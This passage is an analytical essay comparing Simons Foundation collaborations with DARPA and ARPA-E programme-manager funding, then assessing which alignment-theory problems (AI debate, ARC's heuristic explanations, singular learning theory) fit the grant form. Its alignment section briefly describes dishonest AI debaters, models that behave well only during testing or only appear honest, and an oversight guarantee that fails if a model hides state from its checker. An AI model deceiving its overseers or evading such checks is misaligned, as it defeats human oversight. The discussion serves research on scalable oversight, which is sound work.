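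The papers also had other funding. LeBlanc and colleagues thanked the NSF, the US Department of Energy, and Italian and Chinese programmes as well as the Simons Foundation. The foundation supported seven of the 2017 stripe paper's ten authors. Philippe Corboz, who ran one of the four methods, had money from the European Research Council, and two physicists in Marburg who provided a second version of DMRG had German grants. Much of the calculation ran on US government supercomputers.

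Huang, Mendl and colleagues (2017), in *Stripe order from the perspective of the Hubbard model*, also found stripes that year, using both DMRG and a method that works at higher temperatures. None of them is on the foundation's list of the collaboration's members, so physicists would probably have learned in 2017 that the model has stripes even without the collaboration. The collaboration added the side-by-side comparison of energies and of competing patterns.

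The comparisons are the best evidence that the collaborations caused something. A physicist who has spent ten years on one method has little reason to spend months running it on problems someone else chose, when the results may rank it last. In 2015 the coupled cluster and Hartree–Fock specialists did that and published the results. Motta and colleagues noted that such detailed comparisons had been rare for large systems. *Density Matrix Embedding Theory and Strongly Correlated Lattice Systems* (2018), a doctoral thesis on one of the methods, also describes the joint work as meant to resolve the stripe question, which the thesis's earlier, single-method chapter had left open.

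Even this evidence has gaps. LeBlanc and colleagues thought the time was "ripe" for a careful comparison because the methods had improved so much over the previous decade. If they were right, someone else might have organised one a few years later. Only nine of the 25 authors appear on the foundation's list of members. Some of the others were their students and postdocs, but some were outsiders who joined without being funded PIs. That may mean that a comparison needs an organiser and some travel money more than it needs a seven-year grant.

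It is harder to make the same case for the other three teams. Poland and Simmons-Duffin were writing papers together before the grant. The paper that first linked gravity to error correction came out the year before It from Qubit started. Marian Carlson, who directed the foundation's life sciences division, however, told the Simons Foundation in 2020 that the collaborations were advancing science "in ways that probably wouldn't happen otherwise". She may well be right, but she was describing her employer's programme and gave no comparison.

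There seems to be no published independent evaluation of the Simons Collaborations, and there seem to be no prominent critics of this particular form of grant, as opposed to critics of large teams in general. Most of the people who know the programme well have received its money, hope to, or work for the foundation. A scientist who thinks ten individual grants would have been better has little to gain from saying so in public.

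### A test the foundation could run

The foundation already has most of what it needs for a fair test, because every invited team, including those it rejects, submits a full proposal with its aims, members and plans. An evaluator could follow the funded and rejected teams for ten years and record whether each reached its stated aims, what its three best results were, and how many pairs of members wrote their first paper together. A team of 18, the size of the Many Electron collaboration, has 153 possible pairs, so the last count is a fairly sensitive measure of whether people started to work together, though not of how good their work was.

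The evaluator should compare funded teams only with those that came close to winning. Teams that failed at the letter stage were probably weaker or less suitable, so including them would make the grants look better than they are. To judge the best results, the evaluator could send them to specialists without saying which teams had won. The specialists would recognise some of the authors, but they would be less likely to know who had applied and lost.

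Some refused teams will apply again and win later. The evaluator should keep them in the refused group, even though this makes the grant's effect look smaller, because removing them would take out some of the best refused teams. Refused teams will also find other money, so the test measures the effect of a Simons grant compared with whatever else a good team can get, which is what a funder would want to know.

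The biggest difficulty is the small sample. With three awards a year, ten years would give 30 funded teams and perhaps 30 near misses. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference would require an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, which means the typical funded team doing better than roughly three-quarters of the refused ones. A smaller benefit could easily be worth the money and still go undetected. Counts of new co-authors would be easier to interpret, because each team could also be compared with itself before and after the funding decision.

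Proposals that narrowly miss funding still differ slightly from those that win. The foundation could fix that by drawing lots. Suppose reviewers agree on the best proposal in a round but cannot separate the next four, and there is money for two of them. If the foundation chose those two at random, any later difference between the funded and unfunded pairs, averaged over many rounds, would come from the grant. The foundation would lose almost nothing by doing this, since the reviewers had no good reason to prefer one of the four to another.

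None of this tests whether organising researchers as a team matters, because the winners get both the money and the team structure. Andrew Millis told the Simons Foundation that the collaborations were an experiment. To add a control group, the foundation would have to give some of the randomly chosen teams the same total as separate grants, with no director, annual meeting or joint plan. Few applicants would object, since they would still receive $8 million.

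The foundation should also judge the results both when the funding ends and several years later. In 2023, the Many Electron collaboration's last year, the absence of superconductivity in the basic Hubbard model looked like one of its firmest findings.

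## How programme-manager funding differs

The Simons Foundation lets scientists choose a problem, funds them, and mostly leaves them alone until the fourth year. At some US government agencies, an expert hired for a few years chooses the problem, picks the teams, checks their progress every few months, and can change or end their work.

The best known of these agencies is DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military. ARPA-E, the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy, is modelled on DARPA, sits within the Department of Energy and has been funded since 2009. DARPA calls its experts programme managers, while ARPA-E calls them programme directors, although their job has little in common with directing a Simons Collaboration.

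The best numbers come from ARPA-E, which opened its internal records to two outside researchers, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2024), they note that research on DARPA has mostly been qualitative.

### How a manager runs a programme

Programme managers serve three-year terms at ARPA-E and three to five years at DARPA. Most are technical experts from universities or companies. They can't expect a career at the agency, so they gain little from building a record of safe choices.

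According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), new ARPA-E programme managers spend their first 12 to 18 months managing inherited projects while they design a programme of their own. They pitch it to colleagues, who are supposed to attack the idea. Several former managers told the assessment committee that the worst response to a first pitch is no challenge at all.

Each programme has a specific technical target. In 2010, for example, ARPA-E asked for electric-car batteries that cost $250 or less per kilowatt-hour, when a typical battery system cost $800 to $1,200. The manager had $35 million and funded ten teams. Applicants could only propose ways of reaching that target, whereas a Simons team writes its own goals.

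Applicants first send a short concept paper, and the agency encourages some of them to write a full proposal. Both agencies ask applicants to answer a list of questions that George Heilmeier, a DARPA director, drew up in the 1970s. One is what the mid-term and final "exams" will be, which resembles the MPS criterion of measurable goals but adds dates.

At ARPA-E, outside experts score full proposals, and applicants may reply to the criticism. The programme manager then recommends which to fund, and the agency's director nearly always agrees. DARPA does not use outside peer review because it worries that reviewers undervalue really new ideas.

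The manager and each winning team then negotiate a budget, a timetable and milestones. ARPA-E's awards averaged $2.3 million in the years the committee studied, and projects were planned to last six months to four years. Teams usually had to pay 5 to 20 percent of the cost themselves. Some people told the committee that this requirement kept small companies and national laboratories away.

Every quarter the team reports to and meets with the manager. The manager rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed important milestones and may not recover. When a team misses a milestone, the manager tries to find out why, and may change the target, move the date or drop the milestone. If a team meets its milestones easily, the manager may make the later ones harder. Congress expects managers to recommend restructuring or ending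 projects where necessary.

### What ARPA-E's managers did with their power

ARPA-E's programme managers made many changes to projects but ended few of them early. Of the 440 completed projects in the National Academies' analysis, the agency stopped 25 early, or 5.7 percent. Physics Today reported a similar rate in 2014, when ARPA-E had ended 18 of the 362 projects it had funded.

At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or removed. The share with any milestone change is probably higher, because the agency's database did not record changes to the wording or date of an existing milestone. On average, managers added $0.2 million to a project's budget and half a year to its timetable.

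The known record of Simons Collaborations is compatible with a stopping rate of 5.7 percent. If the foundation refused renewal at that rate, the chance of 11 passes in a row would be about 53 percent (0.943^11). The comparison is rough, because an ARPA-E project faces a review every quarter and an MPS team faces one in seven years. But a funder who chooses the ARPA model mainly because it expects managers to stop a lot of failing work will probably be disappointed. Managers mostly change what teams do through the threat of stopping a project and their right to rewrite the plan.

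The quarterly ratings suggest why managers hesitate to stop projects. Managers rated projects red in only 7 percent of quarters, and 34 percent of the projects rated red in one quarter had improved to yellow or green by the next. Automatically ending every red project would have stopped many whose ratings were about to improve.

A better rating does not necessarily mean that a project has improved, because the manager who gives the rating can also change the milestones. A project can turn green because the team solved its problem or because the manager removed the milestone it had missed. The committee could not tell which had happened, because ARPA-E did not systematically record why managers changed milestones.

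Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, found that managers were quicker to cut back struggling projects than to expand successful ones. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management lets a funder take bigger risks at the start, because the funder can limit the losses later.

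That seems right but incomplete. The managers may have been good at spotting weak projects, but a cut can also damage a project by making people leave or abandon half-finished work. Comparing final sizes can't distinguish these explanations.

Seventy percent of the projects had at least one change of manager, because managers leave after three years and projects often last two or three. These projects were no more likely than the others to end early or finish on a red rating, and they were more likely to lead to a patent application. Written milestones may provide most of the continuity, so that a new manager can take over. If so, turnover would do more harm in a field where milestones are hard to write.

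### Choosing what reviewers disagree about

ARPA-E collected review scores but let programme managers ignore them, so Goldstein and Kearney could use proposals from 2009 to 2015 to compare the projects it funded with those it would have funded by score alone. About half the funded projects would not have been funded if the agency had chosen the highest scores.

Managers tended to choose proposals that divided the reviewers, particularly if at least one reviewer was very enthusiastic. They also seemed to favour proposals that reviewers called "creative". The low-scoring proposals they chose did as well on average as their other choices on short-term measures, including publications, patents and investor interest.

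The study cannot show that managers chose better than a panel would have, because nobody knows how the rejected proposals would have done. Patents and papers within a few years are also a poor test of research whose benefits are supposed to come much later. The paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, and Kearney discloses that he works as an investor at a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

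Still, the finding matters for new fields, because a programme manager can fund a proposal that half the specialists dislike, whereas such a proposal would have difficulty meeting the MPS milestone criterion.

A newer review by the National Academies offers more favourable but weaker evidence for the ARPA model. According to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*, the review found that ARPA-E had given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects. These led to at least 173 companies, which raised another $15.2 billion from private investors. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how many of the companies would have existed anyway. The figures are also less relevant to theorists, whose work will rarely lead to a company.

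### Where the model should work

In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018), Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney argue that the programme-manager model suits mission-driven research on early-stage technology, in fields where the usual ways of moving ideas from researchers to users work badly.

The first condition gives a manager a clear goal. "Cheaper batteries" is a mission, and everybody can tell whether a battery is cheaper. The second is about the S-curve, the pattern in which a technology typically improves slowly at first as people put effort into it, then quickly, then slowly again as it reaches its limits. A manager is most useful near the start of the curve, when nobody knows which approach will work and companies are unwilling to take the risk. The third condition is about gaps between people. For example, a university group may have an idea that a company needs, with nobody paid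 to connect them. Part of a DARPA manager's job is to find researchers who don't know each other's work and push them in a common direction.

Pure mathematics mostly fails the first two conditions, because few theorems serve a mission and "performance" has no obvious meaning for a theory. It fits the third better, since mathematicians in different fields often don't notice that they are working on related problems. But It from Qubit got researchers in two separate fields talking without a programme manager, so the third condition alone is a weak reason to choose the ARPA model.

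### The two forms side by side

The cost of oversight is the hardest item to compare. The National Academies gave DARPA's budget as about $3 billion a year with nearly 100 managers, and ARPA-E's as about $280 million with about 15. That is roughly $30 million a year for each DARPA manager and $19 million for each ARPA-E manager. An $8 million grant over four years would take up about a tenth of an ARPA-E manager's portfolio. If the manager and their technical support staff together cost $600,000 a year, which is an assumption, the funder would spend about $260,000 overseeing the grant, or 3 percent of its value.

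In the Simons budget worked out earlier, the administrator and the director's reduced teaching cost $320,000, or 4 percent. The foundation itself needs few staff, and its MPS division lists only two scientists. Management therefore costs about the same under both models, but a team under a programme manager still has to pay for its own coordination.

| | Simons Collaboration (MPS) | Programme manager |
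|---|---|---|
| Who picks the problem | The applicants | The manager, and the applicants propose solutions |
| Who can move money | Each university within its own award, and otherwise the foundation | The manager, usually with the agency's approval |
| When work can stop | In practice after the fourth-year review, though the foundation can give 30 days' notice | At any quarterly review (ARPA-E), or at the end of a phase (many DARPA programmes) |
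| Who may take part | Professors at universities, with others as unfunded members | Universities, companies and national laboratories |
| What counts as success | Scientific impact | Technical targets with dates, then use by others |
| Cost of overseeing $8 million | About $320,000, paid from the grant | About $260,000, paid by the funder, plus the team's own coordination |

Programme-manager funding also takes more of researchers' time. In DARPA's expMath programme on mathematics and AI, a team should expect 36 monthly calls, six two-day meetings and six evaluations over three years, as well as site visits. An MPS team has three annual meetings and three annual reports in the same period.

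### An approach that fails in month 18

Suppose ten groups share an $8 million grant equally and pursue three approaches to one problem. In month 18, somebody finds a counterexample to the conjecture behind the first approach. The three groups working on that approach have spent $900,000 of their $2.4 million share, so $1.5 million is left. If the grant began in September 2026, it is now February 2028, and the postdocs who arrived the previous autumn are six months into three-year contracts.

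Under the Simons rules, each of the three PIs can immediately put their own postdocs on one of the other approaches, as long as the work stays within the aims of the proposal. If the counterexample rules out one of those aims, the PIs need the foundation's written approval for a new one.

The collaboration's director can bring everyone together and argue for a change, but would probably have to ask the foundation to move the $1.5 million to the groups that are doing well.

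The difficult case is when three PIs don't accept that the approach has failed, perhaps because they think a small change to the conjecture will save it. If they carry on and the foundation does nothing, they will spend about another $1.35 million before the result of the fourth-year review arrives, around month 45.

ARPA-E would probably have made each approach a separate project with its own milestones from the start, because the three groups' $2.4 million is close to its average award. At the sixth quarterly review, in month 18, the manager would ask whether the counterexample rules out the whole approach or only one version of it, and could then rewrite the milestones, reduce the budget, or recommend ending the project. Because each approach would have its own contract, the manager could end one without its members having to ask their closest collaborators for a share of their money.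 The $1.5 million could go to the other two projects or to a team nobody had considered at the beginning.

In a programme with phases, the timing of the failure can matter a lot. DARPA's *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026), a call for research on the mathematics of how AI agents communicate, sets out 34 months of work, with a first phase of 16 months. From month 10, teams either finish up or start to prepare for the second phase. If a counterexample appeared in month 14, a team's work could simply stop at the end of the first phase. If it appeared in month 18, the second phase would have just begun, and the manager would have to intervene.

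The manager's advantage is that the $1.5 million saved can pay for more than 12 years of postdoc work, at the $100,000 a year assumed earlier plus 20 percent for indirect costs. But three postdocs who moved to a new city in September may lose their jobs the following spring, and good candidates will remember this when the next programme advertises. A decent manager would let them finish the year on another project, which would use up some of the savings.

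Failures are also often more useful in theory research. A failed battery chemistry may teach the team little that helps with a different one, but a counterexample is often a good result in itself, and the three groups the manager is thinking of cutting understand it best.

### Three programmes that tried it on mathematics

DARPA and ARIA, a similar British agency, have both funded mathematics this way, mostly in AI programmes. The programme designers had to decide what a dated milestone could mean for mathematicians.

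expMath avoids the problem by measuring software. DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics* gives the aim as an AI "co-author" that can propose and prove useful abstractions, and so greatly speed up pure mathematics. Patrick Shafto manages it. DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), the call for proposals, sets a single period of 36 months, which teams were to budget from January 2026. It expects to make several awards, but its overview doesn't give a total budget.

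Some teams build the AI and others test it, and no organisation may do both. The testers might take a research paper and remove one of its lemmas, the smaller results that lead up to the main theorem. The AI then has to guess the missing lemma or an equivalent one, translate it into a language a computer can check, prove it, and explain the proof in ordinary language. The testers have to make sure the missing lemma isn't in the AI's training data.

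DARPA wants the finished systems to succeed on 90 percent of these problems and to be 100 times faster than a graduate student working by hand. Checking the speed target requires timing graduate students on the problems. DARPA (2025) told a prospective applicant that this should ideally happen within a year.

Nobody on expMath has to promise a theorem by a certain date. The tools are tested on results taken from published papers, so the testers already know the answers. This is a clever way to set milestones in mathematics, but it works only for tools that help people do mathematics, and only where there is already finished mathematics to test them on.

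A newer DARPA programme, which looks for weaknesses in the design of financial and energy markets, uses a measure that comes closer to research. Each team writes a mathematical model of a market, states conjectures about it, and tries to prove or disprove them. According to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA IMR program targets weaknesses in market designs* (2026), DARPA's targets are to settle 70 percent of conjectures in the first phase, 80 percent in the second and 95 percent in the third. Since a disproof counts as much as a proof, a team has no reason to hope that its conjecture is true. But the targets encourage teams to state easy conjectures. DARPA reduces this problem by choosing the markets itself in the second phase.

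AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified), which Shafto also manages, is closer to pure theory. DARPA launched it in 2024 because nobody could guarantee what an AI system would be able to do and where it would fail. Its hypothesis is that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, can provide such guarantees for both individual problems and whole classes of problem. Part of the programme works on the theory and part on ways of evaluating AI models.

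That division gives a manager something to check without setting a deadline for proving a theorem. If the theory predicts how well a model will do on some class of problem, the evaluators can run the model to test the prediction. If the theory has produced no predictions by the second year, the manager has a reason to ask questions. The division is less useful for a theory about systems nobody has built yet.

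DARPA has several programmes on the reliability of AI or the mathematics behind it, including AIQ, expMath, MATHBAC and CLARA, and each takes a different approach. CLARA, for example, aims to combine machine learning with automated logical reasoning so that users can verify what the combined system does (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). The National Academies' committee observed that DARPA's offices often support a strategic aim through successive programmes for decades. The agency's horizon may therefore be longer than the Simons Foundation's seven years, even though an individual manager's is much shorter than a Simons director's.

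### Safeguarded AI and a change of plan

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, also gives programme directors fixed terms and a good deal of freedom. David Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI, its £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees for AI. At $1.30 to the pound, that budget is about $77 million, equal to the first-term funding of between nine and ten MPS collaborations.

The idea was to let people use a powerful AI system without having to trust it. Experts would first write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a precise statement of what must not go wrong. The AI would then propose a way of running the grid, together with a proof that, in the model, the chance of a forbidden outcome stays below an agreed limit. A much simpler program would check the proof, and nobody would act on a proposal that failed the check. The guarantee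 depends on the accuracy of the model, so it doesn't cover dangers the modellers left out.

ARIA split the work into three parts: building the mathematical language and tools, building the AI, and trying the method in real industries. It planned to give about £18 million to a single organisation to build the AI.

In late 2025 the programme dropped that £18 million grant, nearly a third of its budget, apparently because general-purpose AI models were improving so fast that a specialised effort of that size no longer made sense. It then put more weight on the mathematical tools, which people could use with whichever models turned out to be best.

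expMath faces the same kind of pressure. When DARPA wrote its call in early 2025, it said that AI efforts in mathematics were aimed at the level of the International Math Olympiad, a competition for school students. According to Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. The next month Axiom, a company that had presented its technology at the expMath kickoff, said that its AI agents had translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry and related fields, into some 16 million lines of computer-checked code. That is the company's own claim, and translating known mathematics is easier than finding new results. But it covers a large part of what DARPA wanted expMath to automate, less than a year after the date from which teams were to budget.

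A manager can respond to news like this within months by raising the targets or by moving the money to something companies won't do. An MPS director with the same proposal would have to persuade nine colleagues, and then the foundation if the collaboration's aims had to change.

### The case for a manager

A programme manager is an outsider on a three-year term, and can cut off a group's funding more easily than a collaboration director can. Directors are professors, who depend on their colleagues for references, invitations, paper reviews and jobs for their students, and expect to for the next 30 years. Few would cut off a friend's group even if the foundation gave them the power to do it.

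The manager can also commission work that a team would not choose for itself, such as expMath's independent testing. An MPS team, by contrast, helps organise the meeting at which the foundation reviews it, and nobody has the job of trying to show that its results are weaker than they look. A manager can also pay two teams to try rival approaches to the same problem, and can fund a company or an independent institute if the best people work there.

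New fields may need programme-manager funding most. If specialists do not yet agree on which problems matter, a committee will tend to fund proposals that nobody objects to, whereas a programme manager can back a risky one and take the blame if it fails.

### The case for a director

Choosing which research to bet on requires someone who understands the field, and in a small area of theory there may be only 20 such people. Most of them would rather do research than spend three years managing it. The director of a collaboration can do both, and stays for the whole grant. Most ARPA-E projects, however, had more than one manager, and each manager handled other projects at the same time.

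The larger problem is the schedule, because theorists often can't say what they will have proved by a given date, and if they can, it is probably because they have nearly proved it already. A team that is rated every quarter will learn to promise results it already has. It can then meet every milestone without lying, but the funder has paid for work that was finished before the milestone was written. A good manager would notice this more easily in battery research, where the target is a number, than in mathematics, where only a few people can tell how hard a lemma is.

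Progress in mathematics can be uneven. DARPA's call for expMath mentions the gap in Andrew Wiles's original proof of Fermat's last theorem, which took more than a year to repair. A manager would have held at least four quarterly reviews in that time, each with no visible progress on the repair. ARPA-E's managers let some projects continue through several quarters rated red, so a patient manager might have left Wiles alone. But Wiles would have had to spend part of that year explaining the lack of progress, and a less confident mathematician might have switched to a safer problem.

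All the figures that favour managers also come from energy technology. The closest to an estimate for theory is that a third of red projects improved by the next quarter. If stalled approaches in mathematics recovered at that rate, a manager who stopped three like the one in month 18 would free $4.5 million and, on average, lose one approach that was going to recover. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the lost approach would have led to. It would be much easier to accept if only one in ten recovered, but nobody has measured the rate for mathematics.

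## Which open problems in alignment theory fit the form

None of the 25 collaborations the Simons Foundation listed in November 2026 is about AI alignment, and there seems to be no public proposal for one. A team may have applied and been rejected, but the foundation doesn't publish the letters it turns down. The programme covers theoretical computer science, so a mathematical problem from alignment theory is eligible. But the six criteria are about science, and warning that AI is dangerous won't make up for a missing milestone or a vague goal.

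Alignment theory contains several quite different problems, and some fit the criteria much better than others. The four below are among the best known.

### Debate between AI systems

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good answers, which works only if someone can tell which answers are good. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that when an answer is too complicated for a person to check, two AI systems should argue about it. One breaks the answer into smaller claims, the other attacks the claim it thinks is wrong, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for a person to judge. For example, two systems might disagree about whether a large change to a program contains a bug. After a few rounds they could be arguing about which version of a software library is installed, which the judge can look up without reading the program.

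The theory is about whether the honest side can always win. In the 2018 version it could, if both debaters had unlimited computing power. Realistic debaters face a loophole called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can break an easy question into claims, one of which must be false, but neither debater can find out which.

Testing whether a number is prime is an example. A computer can quickly establish that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that such a number is prime by splitting all the possible factors into ten ranges and claiming that each range contains none. Both debaters know that at least one of the ten claims is false, but the honest debater can only guess which, because finding out would mean factoring the number, and that could take longer than the age of the universe.

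*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this. Alice still breaks the problem into claims, but instead of having to find the false one, Bob gives a probability that each is true. Alice scores only if she can point to a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If one claim in 100 is false and neither of them knows which, Bob can put 99 percent on each, and Alice has almost nothing to gain. But Alice also loses with some true arguments, because Bob can cast a little doubt on many claims at once. The method therefore needs "stable" arguments, in which a small chance of error in each claim leads to only a small chance of error in the conclusion.

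The newest version, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), is simpler. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a question support her conclusion. If she says 66 do, but there is really no majority, then at most 49 do and at least 17 of her 66 claims are lies. Bob can check one of the 66 at random, with a better than one in four chance of finding a lie. If Alice says only 50 papers support her, a single lie could change the result, and Bob's chance of finding it falls to one in 50. He may then object that her argument is too sensitive to one mistake, and she loses.

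Alice may have to defend her claim about the paper Bob picks by breaking it into 99 more claims. With three levels there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim at each level, he reaches a false claim at the bottom in at least 1 in 64 debates on average, so 293 debates give him at least a 99 percent chance of catching her. The judge answers one simple question per debate, so 293 questions in total instead of 970,299.

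In the 2025 version, Bob could win only on average over many questions, and his best strategy depended on Alice's. In the new version, honesty is the best strategy for each debater on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, collecting people's answers but assuming nothing about how they reach them. The next advance must therefore come from a realistic assumption about human judgement that lets a protocol accept some of the true but delicate arguments it now has to reject, and a proposal could set out to find one.

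Cryptographers are working on the same problem with different methods. Debate works only if one of the two systems argues for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes that assumption for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes this more efficient by saving a copy of the AI model's state and restoring it later. The checker asks the model one question, restores the saved copy and asks another, so the model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first. In a test with a simple image classifier standing in for the human judge, the checker typically consulted the judge about 76 times, whereas a direct calculation could need up to 67 million consultations. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the checker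 doesn't reset.

Debate easily meets the criterion of a recent opening, and it is the easiest of the four problems to set measurable goals for. A team could promise a protocol that tolerates a judge who is wrong 5 percent of the time, or a proof that no such protocol exists, and a reviewer in the fourth year could tell whether the team had delivered.

The milestone criterion is a little harder to meet, because complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, would need to care about the answer for its own sake. There are signs that they would. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a debate a judge has to read. For a question that a circuit with a billion components could answer, about 33 bits are enough. The paper also shows that proving certain problems need even slightly more than this would be progress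 on how large circuits must be to solve a problem, one of the central questions in the field.

Good leaders are available at universities, such as Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT, a well-known cryptographer who co-wrote both papers on checking a single model. Some of the people who know debate best could join only as unfunded members, because Jonah Brown-Cohen is at Google DeepMind and Irving has left the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to help start Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research. The project would also need complexity theorists to work with experimental researchers, since the theorists can prove what follows from an assumption about human judges, but someone else has to test experimentally whether real judges satisfy it.

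The case for a Simons collaboration is weakest on whether the field needs the money. Chen, Kalai and Xi had support from the Alignment Project, a fund led by the British government, and Google DeepMind pays some of the other researchers. The field produced at least four notable theory papers in 2026, so it is not obviously short of money. A team would have to name work that current funders neglect, such as several years of experiments with human judges alongside the theory.

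The larger doubt is whether the theorems will matter. They assume a judge who always answers simple questions correctly, and they describe how ideal debaters would behave, not what training will produce. Resolution's founders, who include Irving, accept that debate would be worthless if training never led the debaters to the honest strategies the theorems describe. Some experiments suggest that debate helps weaker AI models judge stronger ones, but such experiments can't test the theorems directly. Debate still fits the form, and a team could reasonably make this gap one of its research questions.

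### Explaining a network without running it

A company that tests an AI model on a million inputs can easily miss a failure that happens once in ten million. If people then use the model a billion times, the failure will happen about 100 times. Testing also can't distinguish a model that behaves well for good reasons from one that behaves well only during testing.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley founded by Paul Christiano, wants to find a way to explain what a network does from its weights (the numbers that training sets), including on inputs nobody has tried. A mathematical proof would be ideal, but proofs about large networks would usually be impossibly long. ARC is looking for something weaker, which it calls a heuristic argument. This kind of argument assumes that the parts of a network are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

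Suppose a model does something harmful only when two internal signals switch on together, and each switches on for one input in 1,000. If we assume the signals are unrelated, we estimate that they coincide about once in a million inputs. If someone then notices that both respond to the same rare word, the estimate rises to nearly one in 1,000. Neither estimate is a proof, but others can check the reason for the change.

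This approach assumes that when a network does something surprising, there is a reason that someone could state briefly. Eric Neyman of ARC turned this assumption into a precise conjecture in February 2025. A reversible circuit that scrambles 30 bits into 30 other bits has about a million possible inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit is random, each of their outputs has a one in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros, so about 1,000 of them should. The chance that none do is roughly one in 10^445.

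If a circuit nevertheless produces no such outputs, something in its structure must be preventing them. The conjecture is that every such circuit has a short explanation that a fast program will accept, while for 99 percent of random circuits the same program will accept no explanation. The program only has to recognise that the circuit is special. It doesn't need to prove that the outputs are absent, which would probably be too much to hope for.

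Later in 2025 ARC took on the more practical goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights, at least as accurately as someone could by running the network on random inputs for the same computing time. ARC began with networks whose weights are random, because trained networks are harder.

Both goals are measurable, because the conjecture is either true or false and an estimate either beats sampling or doesn't. Whether there has been a recent opening is more doubtful, because the progress so far is mostly a better statement of the problem, and it isn't clear that anyone has a method for solving it.

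The milestone criterion is the main obstacle. A proof of the conjecture would probably interest complexity theorists, and a counterexample would be nearly as informative. But few people outside ARC have worked on it, so a reviewer would have little evidence beyond ARC's own opinion that it matters. The obvious leaders are at ARC and can't receive the money. A professor who took up the problem could apply, but would have to find four or five others willing to spend years on it.

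This problem doesn't yet justify a collaboration of its own. It could be part of a collaboration on debate, since the founders of Resolution think that researchers from other areas of complexity theory may be able to settle the conjectures that ARC's work has produced. The Simons Foundation also has a smaller programme, Targeted Grants in MPS, which it says funds "high-risk projects of exceptional promise" for up to five years. That seems a better match for a bold conjecture that only a few specialists work on.

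### How training shapes behaviour

The Alignment Project describes training today's large models as "an industrial process of running simple update rules for millions of steps". Two networks can do equally well in training and then behave differently on new inputs. If nobody can predict which network training will produce, nobody can be sure that a model that behaved well in training has learned what its makers intended.

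Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, is one attempt to predict this. Ordinary statistics assumes that each setting of a model's parameters gives different behaviour. Neural networks break that assumption badly, because a huge number of different settings can give exactly the same behaviour. Watanabe worked out what happens in such cases. For each type of solution a network might learn, there is a quantity called the free energy:

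free energy ≈ n × L + λ × log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average error per example, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures complexity. A solution that works only if the weights are set very precisely has a high λ. The theory predicts that learning favours the solution with the lowest free energy.

Suppose solution A's error is 0.001 lower per example than solution B's, but A's λ is higher by 10. With few examples, the complexity term outweighs the difference in error, so the less accurate solution B is favoured. Above about 117,000 examples, A is favoured. A network could therefore switch quite suddenly from one solution to another as the number of examples grows, even though the task stays the same.

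In January 2026, George Wang and Daniel Murfet published an experiment that shows why this interests alignment researchers. Murfet is a mathematician who gave up a tenured post to lead research on the theory at the nonprofit Timaeus. Wang and Murfet trained small networks to check whether the brackets in a string were balanced. The networks could get every training example right in more than one way, and these solutions gave different answers on new strings. By giving some training examples more weight than others, the researchers could choose which solution the network learned. An AI company would like to do the same with a model that might learn either to be honest or only to look honest.

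That is still a long way off. The formula describes an idealised learner that considers every possible setting of the weights, while real networks adjust one setting step by step. Nobody has shown that the theory predicts the behaviour of a large commercial model. The founders of Resolution, who include Murfet, also admit that the theory might show when and how to intervene in training without showing what behaviour to aim for.

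#### The collaboration next door

The foundation already funds a similar project, the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, which began in 2025. According to its announcement, the collaboration treats AI as a complex physical system and aims to understand how large networks "learn, compute, scale, reason and imagine". It funds 17 members under Surya Ganguli of Stanford, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Matthieu Wyart, who was also a PI on the glass collaboration.

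It is too early to judge its results, but work that Ganguli did with Mason Kamb before the grant suggests what it might produce. They asked why AI image generators make new pictures when a perfectly trained one should only reproduce its training images. For one common type of generator, they found that the network builds pictures out of small patches from many different training images. Their equations predicted its individual outputs quite closely, which gave a vague question about creativity an answer that others could test.

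Alignment isn't among the collaboration's stated aims, but some of its members work on it. Ganguli and Eva Silverstein, another of the PIs, won one of the first 60 grants from the Alignment Project, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. They are studying a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, and hope to use it to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions instead of simpler, misaligned ones. This is close to the aim of singular learning theory. The separate funding may mean that the Simons grant doesn't cover this work, although scientists tend to seek grants from many sources.

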